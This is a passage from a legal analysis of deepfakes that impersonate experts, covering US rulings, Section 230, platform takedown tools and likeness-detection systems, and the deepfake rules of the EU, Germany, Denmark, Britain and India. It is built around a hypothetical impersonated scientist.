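The ruling also makes section 609.771 harder to defend, because the judge in Franson's case must follow it. Stras relied on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. The state's best reply is probably that a deepfake forges a particular person's words without consent. The Alliance argued in its own name, so listeners could discount its claims accordingly, whereas someone who forges Dr A's voice exploits her credibility. No appeals court has yet decided whether that difference is enough to uphold a deepfake law.

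Trial judges have continued to side with the challengers. In September 2026, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

### The case for these laws, and counter-speech

Supporters of election deepfake laws argue that defamation suits are too slow, because a verdict two years after an election does not lead to a new vote, even if a convincing fake appeared the night before. Defamation law also gives nothing to the voters the fake deceived, which is why California and Hawaii let people other than the candidate sue. The Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, filed a brief defending California's law. There are also real examples of election deepfakes, such as the fake Biden robocalls, which Mendez cited.

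The judges' main answer to deepfakes is counter-speech, the idea that the remedy for false speech is true speech. An expert for the states told both courts that deepfakes spread too fast and are too memorable for corrections to counter them. The challengers' experts pointed to Community Notes, the system on X in which users add corrections to posts, and to studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. One of them added that deepfakes are not unique, because written misinformation can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread.

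Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government, and the states lost because they had not proved that milder measures, such as corrections, would fail. Neither judge found that corrections reliably work, so better evidence could change the result, particularly for a fake released in the last day or two before a vote, when fact-checkers have little time.

Counter-speech is also easier for some victims than for others. A governor can call a press conference, but Dr A may have only a university press office and a few thousand followers, and she may not hear of a fake sent by private message until after the vote. The Supreme Court made a similar point about private people in *Gertz*. However, Dr A has an official recording of her testimony, which is better evidence than most victims can produce.

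Mendez and Park both said that existing laws, such as defamation, privacy and copyright, cover much of the harm. This is largely true of a deepfake that shows a candidate confessing to a crime. It is less convincing for one that shows an expert calmly recanting, because defamation and most publicity laws may not apply. Any copyright in footage of the hearing belongs to whoever filmed it. A state that wanted to protect experts could document this gap, which Hawaii never did for candidates.

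### What a law covering faked experts would need

A legislature would probably do better with a law about forgery than one about elections. A law limited to ballot questions is content-based on its face. A law against passing off a fabricated recording as a living person's real words would apply whatever the subject. A court might still call it content-based, since a judge would have to review the recording to know whether the law applies. But such a law would be closer to the impersonation laws that several justices defended in *Alvarez*.

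An election deepfake law should cover only someone who knows that the recording is fake and means others to think it genuine, which would exclude the legislator's aide who forwards Video 1 in good faith. It should treat flattering and damaging fakes alike, have no special rules for candidates or broadcasters, and let only the person depicted sue. For satire, it should use the reasonable-viewer test and not require a label, so that a voluntary label counts as evidence that nobody would be fooled. Video 2 would then be legal, and the legality of Video 3 would depend on its script.

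The harm requirement is the hardest part of the law to write. Judges want an actual injury, and Stras looked for someone who acted on the lie and suffered for it. Dr A can hardly prove that the video changed a legislator's vote, but she might be able to prove a smaller harm, such as the committee cancelling her second appearance or a client ending her contract. The law could also let her recover what she spent on correcting the record, though it is uncertain whether a court would accept that as enough. Covering private messages counted against Hawaii's law, but a requirement of proven harm would at least make it easier to include them, since fraud can also be committed by letter.

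Stras's objection to orders based on suspicion suggests that a judge should issue an order only after hearing both sides and finding that the recording is fake, and that the order should cover only that recording. With the official video of the hearing in evidence, this might take weeks rather than years, but that is still too slow if Video 1 reaches the legislators the night before they vote.

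## When platforms and AI companies must act

A court order that takes weeks may come too late for Dr A, but YouTube or TikTok can delete a video in minutes without a judge's order or knowing who made it. Most impersonated experts therefore need the platform to act, but in the United States it usually has no legal duty to remove the fake.

### John Mearsheimer and the 43 channels

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, got most of the fake videos of him removed, but it took months. One showed him commenting on tensions between Japan and China. Another, with a Mandarin voiceover, had him say that American influence in Asia was weakening. His office found 43 YouTube channels posting such videos and asked YouTube to remove hundreds of them, according to eNCA's *Whack-a-mole* (2026).

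YouTube's complaint process made removal slow. The office could report a whole channel only if Mearsheimer's name or picture appeared in its title, description or avatar. Otherwise it had to send a separate request for every video, which kept one employee busy. New channels kept appearing, some under names like "Jhon Mearsheimer". YouTube eventually closed 41 of the 43 channels, but by then many of the clips had large audiences.

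The clip about Japan also appeared on TikTok, though eNCA does not report what TikTok did about it. TikTok removed a deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney after it had received more than two million views. Four posts with other versions were still up when researchers checked, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025).

Mearsheimer's office had also missed some channels. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found 15 more that he had not known about, with over 170,000 subscribers in total and over 200 fakes in Spanish, a language he says he barely speaks (*A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes*, 2026). Maldita.es reported one channel, and YouTube removed it shortly afterwards. Journalists often seem to get faster results than victims do. TikTok acted on the fakes of David Taylor-Robinson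 and Maurice Sholas after Full Fact and a television reporter contacted it, and Meta took down a page with a fake Jimmy Kimmel after NPR sent it an example.

Some of the Spanish-language channels later replaced their fakes with videos of village life in Pakistan, keeping the old links and view counts. An expert told Maldita.es that this preserves a channel's value while lowering the risk of complaints. Replacing a video can also destroy evidence, so a victim who may want to sue should save a copy of each fake before complaining.

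In *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem* (2026), Mearsheimer wrote that some AI fakes of him had fooled people who know him well. He planned to start his own YouTube channel to help viewers avoid the fakes, as the economist Jeffrey Sachs had already done. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek minister, gave up asking platforms to remove fakes of him because new ones kept replacing them.

### How Section 230 protects a platform

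Mearsheimer had to rely on YouTube's own rules because of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

Suppose a stranger posts Video 1, the false recantation, on YouTube, and Dr A sues YouTube for defamation. A judge would go through the sentence in steps:

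1. Is YouTube an "interactive computer service"? The definition covers almost any website or app with many users, so it is.
2. Does the claim treat YouTube as the publisher or speaker of the video? It does, because a defamation plaintiff has to show that the defendant published the statement.
3. Did someone else provide the video? The stranger did. YouTube would lose its protection only if it was itself responsible, at least "in part", for creating or developing the video.

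Dr A would therefore lose, even if she had already told YouTube the video was fake. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. A federal appeals court held that his complaints did not make AOL liable. The judges reasoned that if complaints could create liability, online services would have a strong incentive to delete anything anyone complained about.

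Another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. YouTube therefore faces little legal risk under American law whether it deletes Video 1 or leaves it up. Section 230 doesn't protect the person who made the video, and it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

### The exception for intellectual property

Section 230 also has no effect on "any law pertaining to intellectual property", of which copyright is the clearest example. A platform that receives a valid copyright notice must remove the material promptly to keep its protection from copyright claims. This can help an expert if a fake video reuses footage she owns, but she often doesn't own the footage, and a newly generated video may not copy any particular recording.

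The right of publicity is harder to classify because it comes from state law. Federal appeals courts in the West and the East have reached opposite conclusions.

Perfect 10, a publisher of pictures of models, sued two businesses that provided hosting and payment services to websites with allegedly stolen images. One of its claims was for violation of the right of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim because it read "intellectual property" to mean only "federal intellectual property." The judges reasoned that state laws vary widely and people in every state can see the same web page, so a service would never know when it was protected if each state could define intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit covers California and other western states, where many large platforms have their headquarters.

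The Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Someone had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, in a convenience store without her knowledge, and the picture later appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. The court allowed her to sue Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The majority noted that Congress had written "any law", not "any federal law", and that other parts of Section 230 specify federal or state law. It also found that several legal dictionaries count publicity rights as intellectual property. Judge Robert Cowen dissented, preferring the Ninth Circuit's reading and objecting that the majority was creating a split between the appeals courts.

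The same claim can therefore succeed or fail depending on where it is brought. If Facebook carries Video 4, in which Dr A endorses a product, Section 230 does not block a publicity claim against Facebook in Philadelphia under the Pennsylvania statute, but it does block one in Los Angeles, even though California's publicity law protects her more in some ways.

Dr A may not be able to sue in Philadelphia, however. Hepp had also sued Reddit and Imgur, but the court dismissed them because their business in Pennsylvania had too little to do with her photograph. A platform's terms of service may also require users to sue in California. Pennsylvania requires plaintiffs to show that their identity has commercial value, which is harder for a computer scientist than for a television presenter like Hepp.

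*Hepp* would not help Dr A much against Video 1, because the Third Circuit called its ruling narrow and stressed that the case involved a misleading advertisement, not protected speech. For Video 4, she could add a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act. Because the act is federal, that claim may fall within the exception even in California, but she would still have to show that the platform itself was responsible for the deception.

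### California's AB 2655 and the Minnesota case

California tried to require large platforms to remove election deepfakes. AB 2655, the companion to the state's ban on posting them, gave platforms 72 hours to take down reported fakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X Corp. and the video site Rumble joined the challenge to the law.

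On 5 August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides California's AB 2655. He said of the platforms that "they don't have anything to do with these videos". A state that penalises a platform for failing to delete a user's video treats the platform as the video's publisher, which Section 230 prohibits. Adams (2025) quotes Mendez in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos* as saying that "no parts of A.B. 2655 can be salvaged". Mendez did not rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment. His final judgment permanently blocked the law, MLex reports in *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025). California has appealed.

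If the ruling stands, Section 230 would also override a state law requiring platforms to take down forged recordings of scientists and other experts, even if the law were narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

X made the same argument against Minnesota's election deepfake law, but the court did not decide it. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, Judge Laura Provinzino held in *X Corp. v. Ellison* in December 2025 that X lacked standing to raise Section 230 because it had not shown that the law was likely to be used against it. The law requires an intent to hurt candidates or influence elections. X's lawyer admitted that the company did not spread deepfakes with that intent, and the judge found it "agnostic about a user's motivation" for posting a fake.

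The two rulings are consistent. California's law required platforms to delete certain content, so X could challenge it directly. Minnesota's law applies to people with a particular intent, and X lost because it said it had no such intent. The Minnesota law is therefore poorly suited to forcing platforms to remove content. X's separate First Amendment claim was still pending after the ruling.

### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule

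Congress can impose duties that states can't, because Section 230 does not override later federal statutes. It did so in the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, the act has also required websites and apps built around user content to give victims a way to request removal.

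The request must be signed, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that the victim did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply. A platform that removes something lawful by mistake is not liable if it acted in good faith.

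The act covers images that show nudity or sexual conduct. It leaves out deepfakes without sexual content, as NPR noted in its report on the fake late-night hosts. A deepfake of a fully dressed scientist talking about AI safety is not covered, no matter how realistic it is, how many people believe it or how much it damages her career. A cloned voice on its own is not covered either.

Sexual images are easier to regulate this way because a moderator can usually see that an image is sexual, and the platform doesn't have to decide whether the person in it really did what it shows. With Video 1, a moderator would need to know what Dr A told the legislature, whether she had since changed her mind and whether the clip was satire. Moderators would struggle to do that well for every complaint in 48 hours. The NO FAKES Act would extend a federal takedown procedure to such videos, but it is still a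 bill.

### Whether Section 230 protects the company that makes the tool

Section 230 protects services from liability for information that someone else provided. This protection applies less clearly to a company whose software generates a speech in Dr A's voice than to a website that hosts the finished video. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether a service "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful.

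The closest decisions so far concern Meta's advertising tools. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, sued over Facebook advertisements that used his likeness to promote cryptocurrency scams. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), he alleged that Meta had known about the scams since 2019 and that its tools, some of them driven by AI, helped create and target the advertisements. The judge declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disputed how much Meta's tools had contributed. Impersonated experts in California may therefore have a way around *CCBill*. A platform that helped make the advertisement may have no immunity, in which case they would not need the intellectual property exception.

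In *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of fraudulent advertisements. But the judge later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In *Suddeth v. Meta*, also decided in March, the Section 230 defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had complained mainly about how Meta's algorithms promoted the advertisements.

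A company that loses an early ruling on Section 230 may now have to defend the whole case. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal such a ruling, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. That gives a victim more leverage in settlement talks.

For a deepfake tool, the result may depend on what the user supplied. If the maker of Video 1 uploads Dr A's picture, a sample of her voice and a finished script, the company can argue that its software only combined what he gave it. Dr A would reply that the harm comes from her apparent voice and face speaking those words, which the software produced. Her argument would be stronger if the company also supplied the likeness. When Maldita.es asked the video generator HeyGen for a video of Mearsheimer discussing Ukraine in Spanish, it produced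 one within minutes. His likeness was already in HeyGen's gallery of avatars, under the name David.

Even if a company loses Section 230 protection, Dr A would still have to prove defamation or another claim, including fault. *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how difficult that can be when software generates the words.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota has tried regulating the tools directly. In May 2026 its legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban technology that creates fake nude images of real people. Companies face fines of $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can edit and generate images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated free speech.

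Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes two of his reasons. xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it didn't really fear irreparable harm. The public interest also tipped "steeply in favor of the State", because xAI did not dispute that nudified images do harm or that Minnesota had an interest in stopping them.

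Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. xAI gave notice that it would ask the Eighth Circuit to review the decision, and the state asked Frank to dismiss the case.

The case shows that a state can, at least for now, enforce a law against the maker of a tool as well as its users. The reasoning applies less well to political or scientific speech. A state that banned tools from generating realistic videos of scientists would find it much harder to show undisputed harm, since the same tools make satire, documentaries and authorised lectures. Courts also protect speech about public affairs more strongly than almost any other kind, as the rulings on election deepfakes show.

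A company can train a filter to detect nudity, but not to detect from a script whether Dr A would really say it. The company could instead refuse to copy anyone who has not given permission. A law requiring this would be simpler to follow, but it would block Video 2, the labelled satire, because few people consent to being mocked. Blocking satire by law raises a constitutional problem that does not arise when a company adopts the same rule voluntarily.

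### Labels and YouTube's likeness detection

The large platforms adopted most of their protections for experts voluntarily. YouTube, TikTok and Meta all require users to label realistic AI-generated content, and TikTok and Meta say they may remove fakes or penalise users who break their rules. Compliance is patchy. Of the 15 Spanish-language channels with fakes of Mearsheimer, only six used YouTube's label, and not on every video. The label appears briefly when a video starts and again in the full description, where many viewers won't see it.

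YouTube also offers likeness detection, a tool that scans new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. It first tested the tool with creators who earn money on the platform. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates, whom it declined to name, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) announced that celebrities could join even without a channel. In May YouTube began opening the tool to all creators aged 18 or over, as PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reports.

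Dr A can probably use YouTube's tool for finding fakes, but she should enrol before anyone posts a fake of her. According to YouTube's help page, users need to own or manage a channel, provide government identification and record a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days. The tool then checks each new upload once, so it won't find a fake that someone posted earlier. It also isn't available in every country.

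Enrolling would have saved Mearsheimer's office some searching, because the tool looks for a face regardless of the channel's name. PPC Land notes that YouTube doesn't accept privacy complaints on behalf of co-workers or employees, but managers or editors appointed by a channel owner can review matches and request removals.

A match does not guarantee removal. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube promises to preserve parody and satire, including videos that criticise world leaders. Its reviewers therefore have to make much the same judgement about Video 3, the unlabelled satire, as a court would, but without hearing evidence from both sides.

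There appears to be no independent test of how well the tool works, and YouTube calls it experimental and tells users that it may miss fakes. YouTube has described the number of removal requests as "very small", according to TechYes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults*. That could mean that harmful fakes are rare, that few targets have enrolled, or that the tool misses many fakes.

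As of spring 2026, the tool searched only for faces, although YouTube hoped to add voices during the year. It would therefore miss a video that played Dr A's cloned voice over a photograph of the legislature. Many of the fake Kimmel monologues already show his face only briefly.

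## How Europe, Britain and India differ

In the United States, Dr A can seldom get Video 1, which falsely shows her recanting, removed before a trial, and Section 230 protects the platform that carries it. A German judge could order the maker to take it down within days, while an English judge might decide she has no claim. The rules differ mainly on four points: whether the maker has to be selling something, whether the fake has to deceive, how much they allow for satire, and who has to remove the video.

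| | Commercial use needed? | Deception needed? | Satire | Who must remove the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but purely personal use is exempt | It must look authentic | Needs only an unobtrusive disclosure | Nobody; the maker must label it |
| Germany | No | No, but it makes the case much stronger | Protected if viewers can recognise it | The platform, after notice, including near-copies |
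| Denmark (bill) | No | It must look realistic | Exempt, unless it is dangerous misinformation | The platform, or the maker under a court order |
| Britain | For passing off, in effect yes; for defamation, no | Yes | Depends on what the audience would believe | The platform risks liability if it ignores a notice |
| India | Usually | Not always | Protected in principle | The platform, within hours of an order |

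### The European Union's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial by the time viewers first see it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

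The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The EU amended the AI Act earlier that summer through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, the package changed only one date in Article 50, though many people took it for a general delay. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it, and systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* points out that the deepfake duty had no such grace period. Content already circulating before August doesn't need a label, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

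The disclosure duty is lighter for deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works. The maker must still disclose that the work contains artificial content, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A director could presumably put a notice at the start of a film and leave the scenes unmarked. Video 3, the realistic satire without a label, would still break the rule. An American court would probably strike down even this lighter duty as compelled speech.

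The AI Act exempts people who use AI for a "personal non-professional activity". A national regulator could fine a lobbying firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for making Video 1 without a label. But the labelling duty may not apply to a private opponent of Dr A who made the same video at home. Net Influencer notes that it is unclear how this exemption applies to individual creators who use somebody else's tool.

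Article 50 also does little for the person in the video. Dr A can complain to the regulator, but the article gives her no right to damages or removal, and a maker who labels the video has met his duty even if she never agreed to appear. Anyone who wants to deceive a legislature will leave the label off and hope to avoid being identified.

Removal depends on a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and don't act promptly. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk describes this way of reporting fakes in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). But other laws, often national ones, mostly determine what is illegal, so Dr A's position in Berlin may be quite different from her position in another EU capital.

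### Germany and the Hirschhausen decision

German law comes closest to covering a fake in which someone calmly and respectably recants their views. Its courts recognise a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. In the *Soraya* case, a magazine had published an invented interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of 15,000 marks to her in 1973, and she did not have to show that the invented answers disgraced her.

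LG München I's *Beschluss v. 03.07.2025* (2025), an order from a Munich regional court, applied the same right to a platform. According to the editors' summary of the order, the right covers a person's social reputation, her control over how she appears in public, and deception about her identity. A court can order a platform to stop making the material available if the platform gets clear notice of a violation and doesn't act within a reasonable time.

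The leading decision on deepfakes of experts concerns Eckart von Hirschhausen, a physician and television presenter. Videos on Facebook falsely showed him advertising weight-loss products. Meta had received notice of one fake, and the parties disputed what it then had to do about a nearly identical one. On 4 March 2025, in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled that a host with notice of an unlawful post must also block posts with equivalent content, even if the victim doesn't send another notice. MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* gives the case number as 16 W 10/25.

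Hirschhausen's lawyers, SKW Schwarz, translate the court's term for such copies as "semantically identical". The term covers posts with the same text and pictures but a different size, crop or colour filter, and posts with an added caption that doesn't change the meaning. A Frankfurt judge might well treat the retouched fake of Maurice Sholas as a copy. The duty would have helped John Mearsheimer less, because many of the fakes of him, spread across 43 channels, had different scripts, and a new script with a new meaning probably requires a new notice.

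The same Frankfurt court had ruled on an invented quotation a year earlier, on 25 January 2024. A meme on Facebook showed the Green politician Renate Künast next to the words "Integration starts with you as a German learning Turkish!", which she had never said. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) reports that the judges considered it reasonable for Facebook to have people assess individual posts where software could not. The remark embarrassed Künast politically, but many Germans could hold that opinion without shame, so her case is a closer parallel to Video 1 than the weight-loss advertisements in the Hirschhausen case.

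Requiring human review may conflict with EU law, which forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything users post. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed orders against content equivalent to a post already found unlawful, but only if the platform doesn't have to make an independent assessment. A filter that compares pictures can't distinguish a copy of a fake from a news report that shows the fake to expose it, so a platform that fears liability may delete both. In February 2025, Germany's highest civil court paused the appeal in Künast's case to wait for another EU ruling, so the Frankfurt judges decided Hirschhausen's case a few weeks later without its guidance.

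German satirists have strong constitutional protection, but a 2005 Constitutional Court ruling limits it. A business magazine had mounted the head of Ron Sommer, then the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body, sitting on a crumbling letter T. Readers could see that this was a joke, but not that the magazine had also slightly stretched his face. The court held that freedom of opinion did not protect this hidden change, because people assume that a photograph of a face shows what the person looks like. A judge who applied this reasoning to Video 3 could accept the satire and still object that viewers couldn't tell that Dr A's performance was artificial.

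Dr A's claim over Video 1 would therefore be strong. She would not need to prove commercial use, actual malice or damage to her reputation. Even the private email to a dozen legislators could violate her right, because the wrong is attributing the words to her. German judges also grant pretrial injunctions much more readily than American judges do, sometimes within days, though Hirschhausen had to appeal to get his.

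### Denmark's bill on realistic imitations

A Danish government bill would write a similar protection into statute. It would amend the Copyright Act to prohibit sharing a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. It would also protect performances by artists. The proposal drew international headlines in the summer of 2025, and Denmark promoted it while chairing meetings of EU governments later that year, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

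The proposal was still a bill in early December 2026, though some reports had treated it as law. The first draft set a starting date of 31 March 2026, but no law had passed by then. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the new year.

Denmark's proposed right against deepfakes resembles the one in the American NO FAKES Act. It belongs to everyone, famous or not, and in the 2025 draft lasts until 50 years after death. The imitation has to look realistic, but the person imitated doesn't have to show that it fooled anyone or made any money. A victim could claim damages and ask a court to order removal, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains. The government mainly wants platforms to delete fakes quickly, and a clear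 national prohibition would make it easier to report a fake as illegal under the Digital Services Act.

Denmark's deepfake bill exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover misinformation that poses a serious danger to others. The think tank Justitia objected to this wording when the government consulted on the first draft. "Misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, so a satirist can't know in advance whether officials or judges will apply the word to a joke about them. A parliamentary question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, raised that concern with the minister and asked whether the government had documented any deepfake that threatened Danish democracy.

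Stampe concedes that courts will find the line hard to draw. Someone once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that she would find such a video very intrusive even if it ended with the word "satire" or came from a satire page. Her bill may still leave that kind of video legal.

Other critics accept the aim but object to putting the right in copyright law. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright exists largely so that people can license and sell their works, whereas this right is meant to stop material from circulating. The minister was asked to explain this tension in another question in the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025). Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, also criticise the copyright approach, partly on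 the practical ground that a right that works like property encourages contracts in which people sign away the rights to their faces.

If someone posted Video 1 publicly, Dr A would have a good claim under the Danish bill. A sober recantation isn't satire, and the maker could hardly call the video social criticism when he had falsely attributed the criticism to her. She wouldn't need to be Danish, because the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) extends the protection to "all natural persons, including foreign nationals". But the draft applies only to imitations made available to the public, so the private email to a dozen legislators would probably fall outside it.

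### Britain: passing off and serious harm

Britain has no general right to control one's own image, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya advises that victims of deepfakes have to rely on some other legal claim. The usual claim for a false endorsement is passing off, a judge-made rule against misleading customers. The claimant must prove goodwill (roughly, the power of a name to attract business), a misrepresentation that exploits it, and resulting damage.

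In the leading case, *Irvine v. Talksport* (2002), the High Court held that a radio station was liable for passing off because it had falsely suggested that the racing driver Eddie Irvine endorsed it. The station, Talk Radio, had obtained a photograph of Irvine holding a mobile phone, replaced the phone with a radio carrying the station's name, and sent the result to potential advertisers. An appeal court later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, which it considered the least he would have charged. Video 4 similarly shows Dr A endorsing a product, but she would need to show that her name had commercial appeal. David Taylor-Robinson, who was impersonated to sell a probiotic, might struggle to show this if he has never used his name commercially.

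Passing off does not fit Video 1, since nobody is selling anything. The remaining claim is defamation, and English law is in some ways more favourable to claimants than American law. A public figure doesn't have to prove actual malice, and the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement is true. But since the Defamation Act 2013, a statement in England and Wales counts as defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019) that claimants must prove this from the statement's actual or likely effect, not just from how bad the words sound.

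The fake video of George Freeman changing parties shows how much defamation law leaves out. To win, he would have had to prove that appearing to join a lawful party seriously lowered him in the eyes of reasonable people generally. Dr A would face the same difficulty with a fake that showed them changing their mind for competent reasons.

She might do better with a little-used section of British copyright law that forbids falsely naming someone as the author of a work. Alan Clark, a member of parliament known for his indiscreet diaries, used it against the Evening Standard over a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". The column named its real author, but Clark's name and photograph were more prominent. In *Clark v. Associated Newspapers* (1998), the judge found that a substantial number of readers would think Clark had written it, and ruled for him on both false attribution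 and passing off. A script for a false recantation is arguably a written work too, but no leading case applies the section to a deepfake. The section also covers issuing or communicating a work to the public, so the private email would again be a problem.

Clark's victory also shows a risk for satirists. The court gave weight to the readers who would be misled, whereas the Texas and Washington judges who protected written satire refused to treat readers' confusion as decisive.

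A website that hosts a defamatory post has a defence under the 2013 Act, but can lose it if the victim can't identify the author and the website ignores a proper notice. In practice, Mishcon de Reya finds platforms "often slow to react", which matches Taylor-Robinson's experience with TikTok.

Performers are now campaigning for a statutory right. On 30 November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights" for performers, politicians and the public (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026). Its signatories included the actor Brian Cox. Inquisitr reports that more than 5,000 union members signed, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, puts the total above 6,000.

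An actor with commercial goodwill can sue for passing off, so the letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" is too strong, but it is close to the truth for a scientist whose double is not used to sell anything. The government opened a consultation that covered digital replicas in December 2024, but almost two years later it had not created a right covering them. In early 2026 it announced a plan for a framework to identify gaps in deepfake detection, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Deepfakes in the UK* (2026). Better detection would help Dr A prove that a video is fake, but it would not give her legal grounds to have it removed.

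### India's court-made personality rights

India has no statute on personality rights either, but its judges have been much more willing to protect them. They combine privacy, which the Supreme Court treats as part of the constitutional right to life and liberty, with passing off and trademark law. In *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India* (2023), the Delhi High Court barred a group of defendants from using the film star's name, face, voice or manner of speaking without consent, and expressly mentioned AI tools.

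Doctors have obtained similar orders. Devi Shetty, a heart surgeon, and Narayana Health, the hospital group he founded, sued over misleading social media videos that exploited his name and face. In *Devi Prasad Shetty v. Medicine Me* (2024), the Delhi High Court granted an interim injunction against the people using his identity and ordered the material removed. Such an order can come within days of filing and cover unknown defendants, and it often lets the claimant report further links as they appear. This is far more practical for an impersonated doctor than an American lawsuit against "John Doe".

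Judges often issue these fast orders after hearing only the claimant, and because the makers of fakes seldom appear, few cases reach a full trial that would define the right. There may be nobody in court to argue that a particular clip was satire, a defence the Delhi High Court recognises. In *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus Funware* (2023), a dispute over digital cards of cricketers, the court said that publicity rights do not override satire, parody, news or art, and in 2024 it declined to order the immediate removal of a humorous video about the actor Jackie Shroff. But a broad order against unnamed people can still lead a platform to delete a joke before its author hears about the case.

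India's central government amended its rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic synthetic content and to give platforms three hours, down from 36, to act on a removal order from a court or the government. When a victim complains about sexual images or electronic impersonation, the limit is two hours. That is fast enough to matter the night before a vote, but it leaves hardly any time to check whether the complaint is true. The government can also use its three-hour removal orders against its critics.

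Dr A's claim over Video 1 is less certain to succeed than these orders suggest. Most of the successful claimants were famous, and the defendants were mostly exploiting their fame for money. Her best argument is that the Indian right is also based on privacy and dignity, which can be violated even when nothing is sold. A Delhi judge would quite possibly grant her an interim order on that basis, without deciding whether the right covers political speech.

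### When the maker, the platform and the victim are in different countries

Suppose Dr A lives in Berlin, the maker of Video 1 lives in Texas, and the video is on YouTube. To sue both the maker and YouTube, she has to find a court with authority over each defendant, and then get its order enforced where that defendant is.

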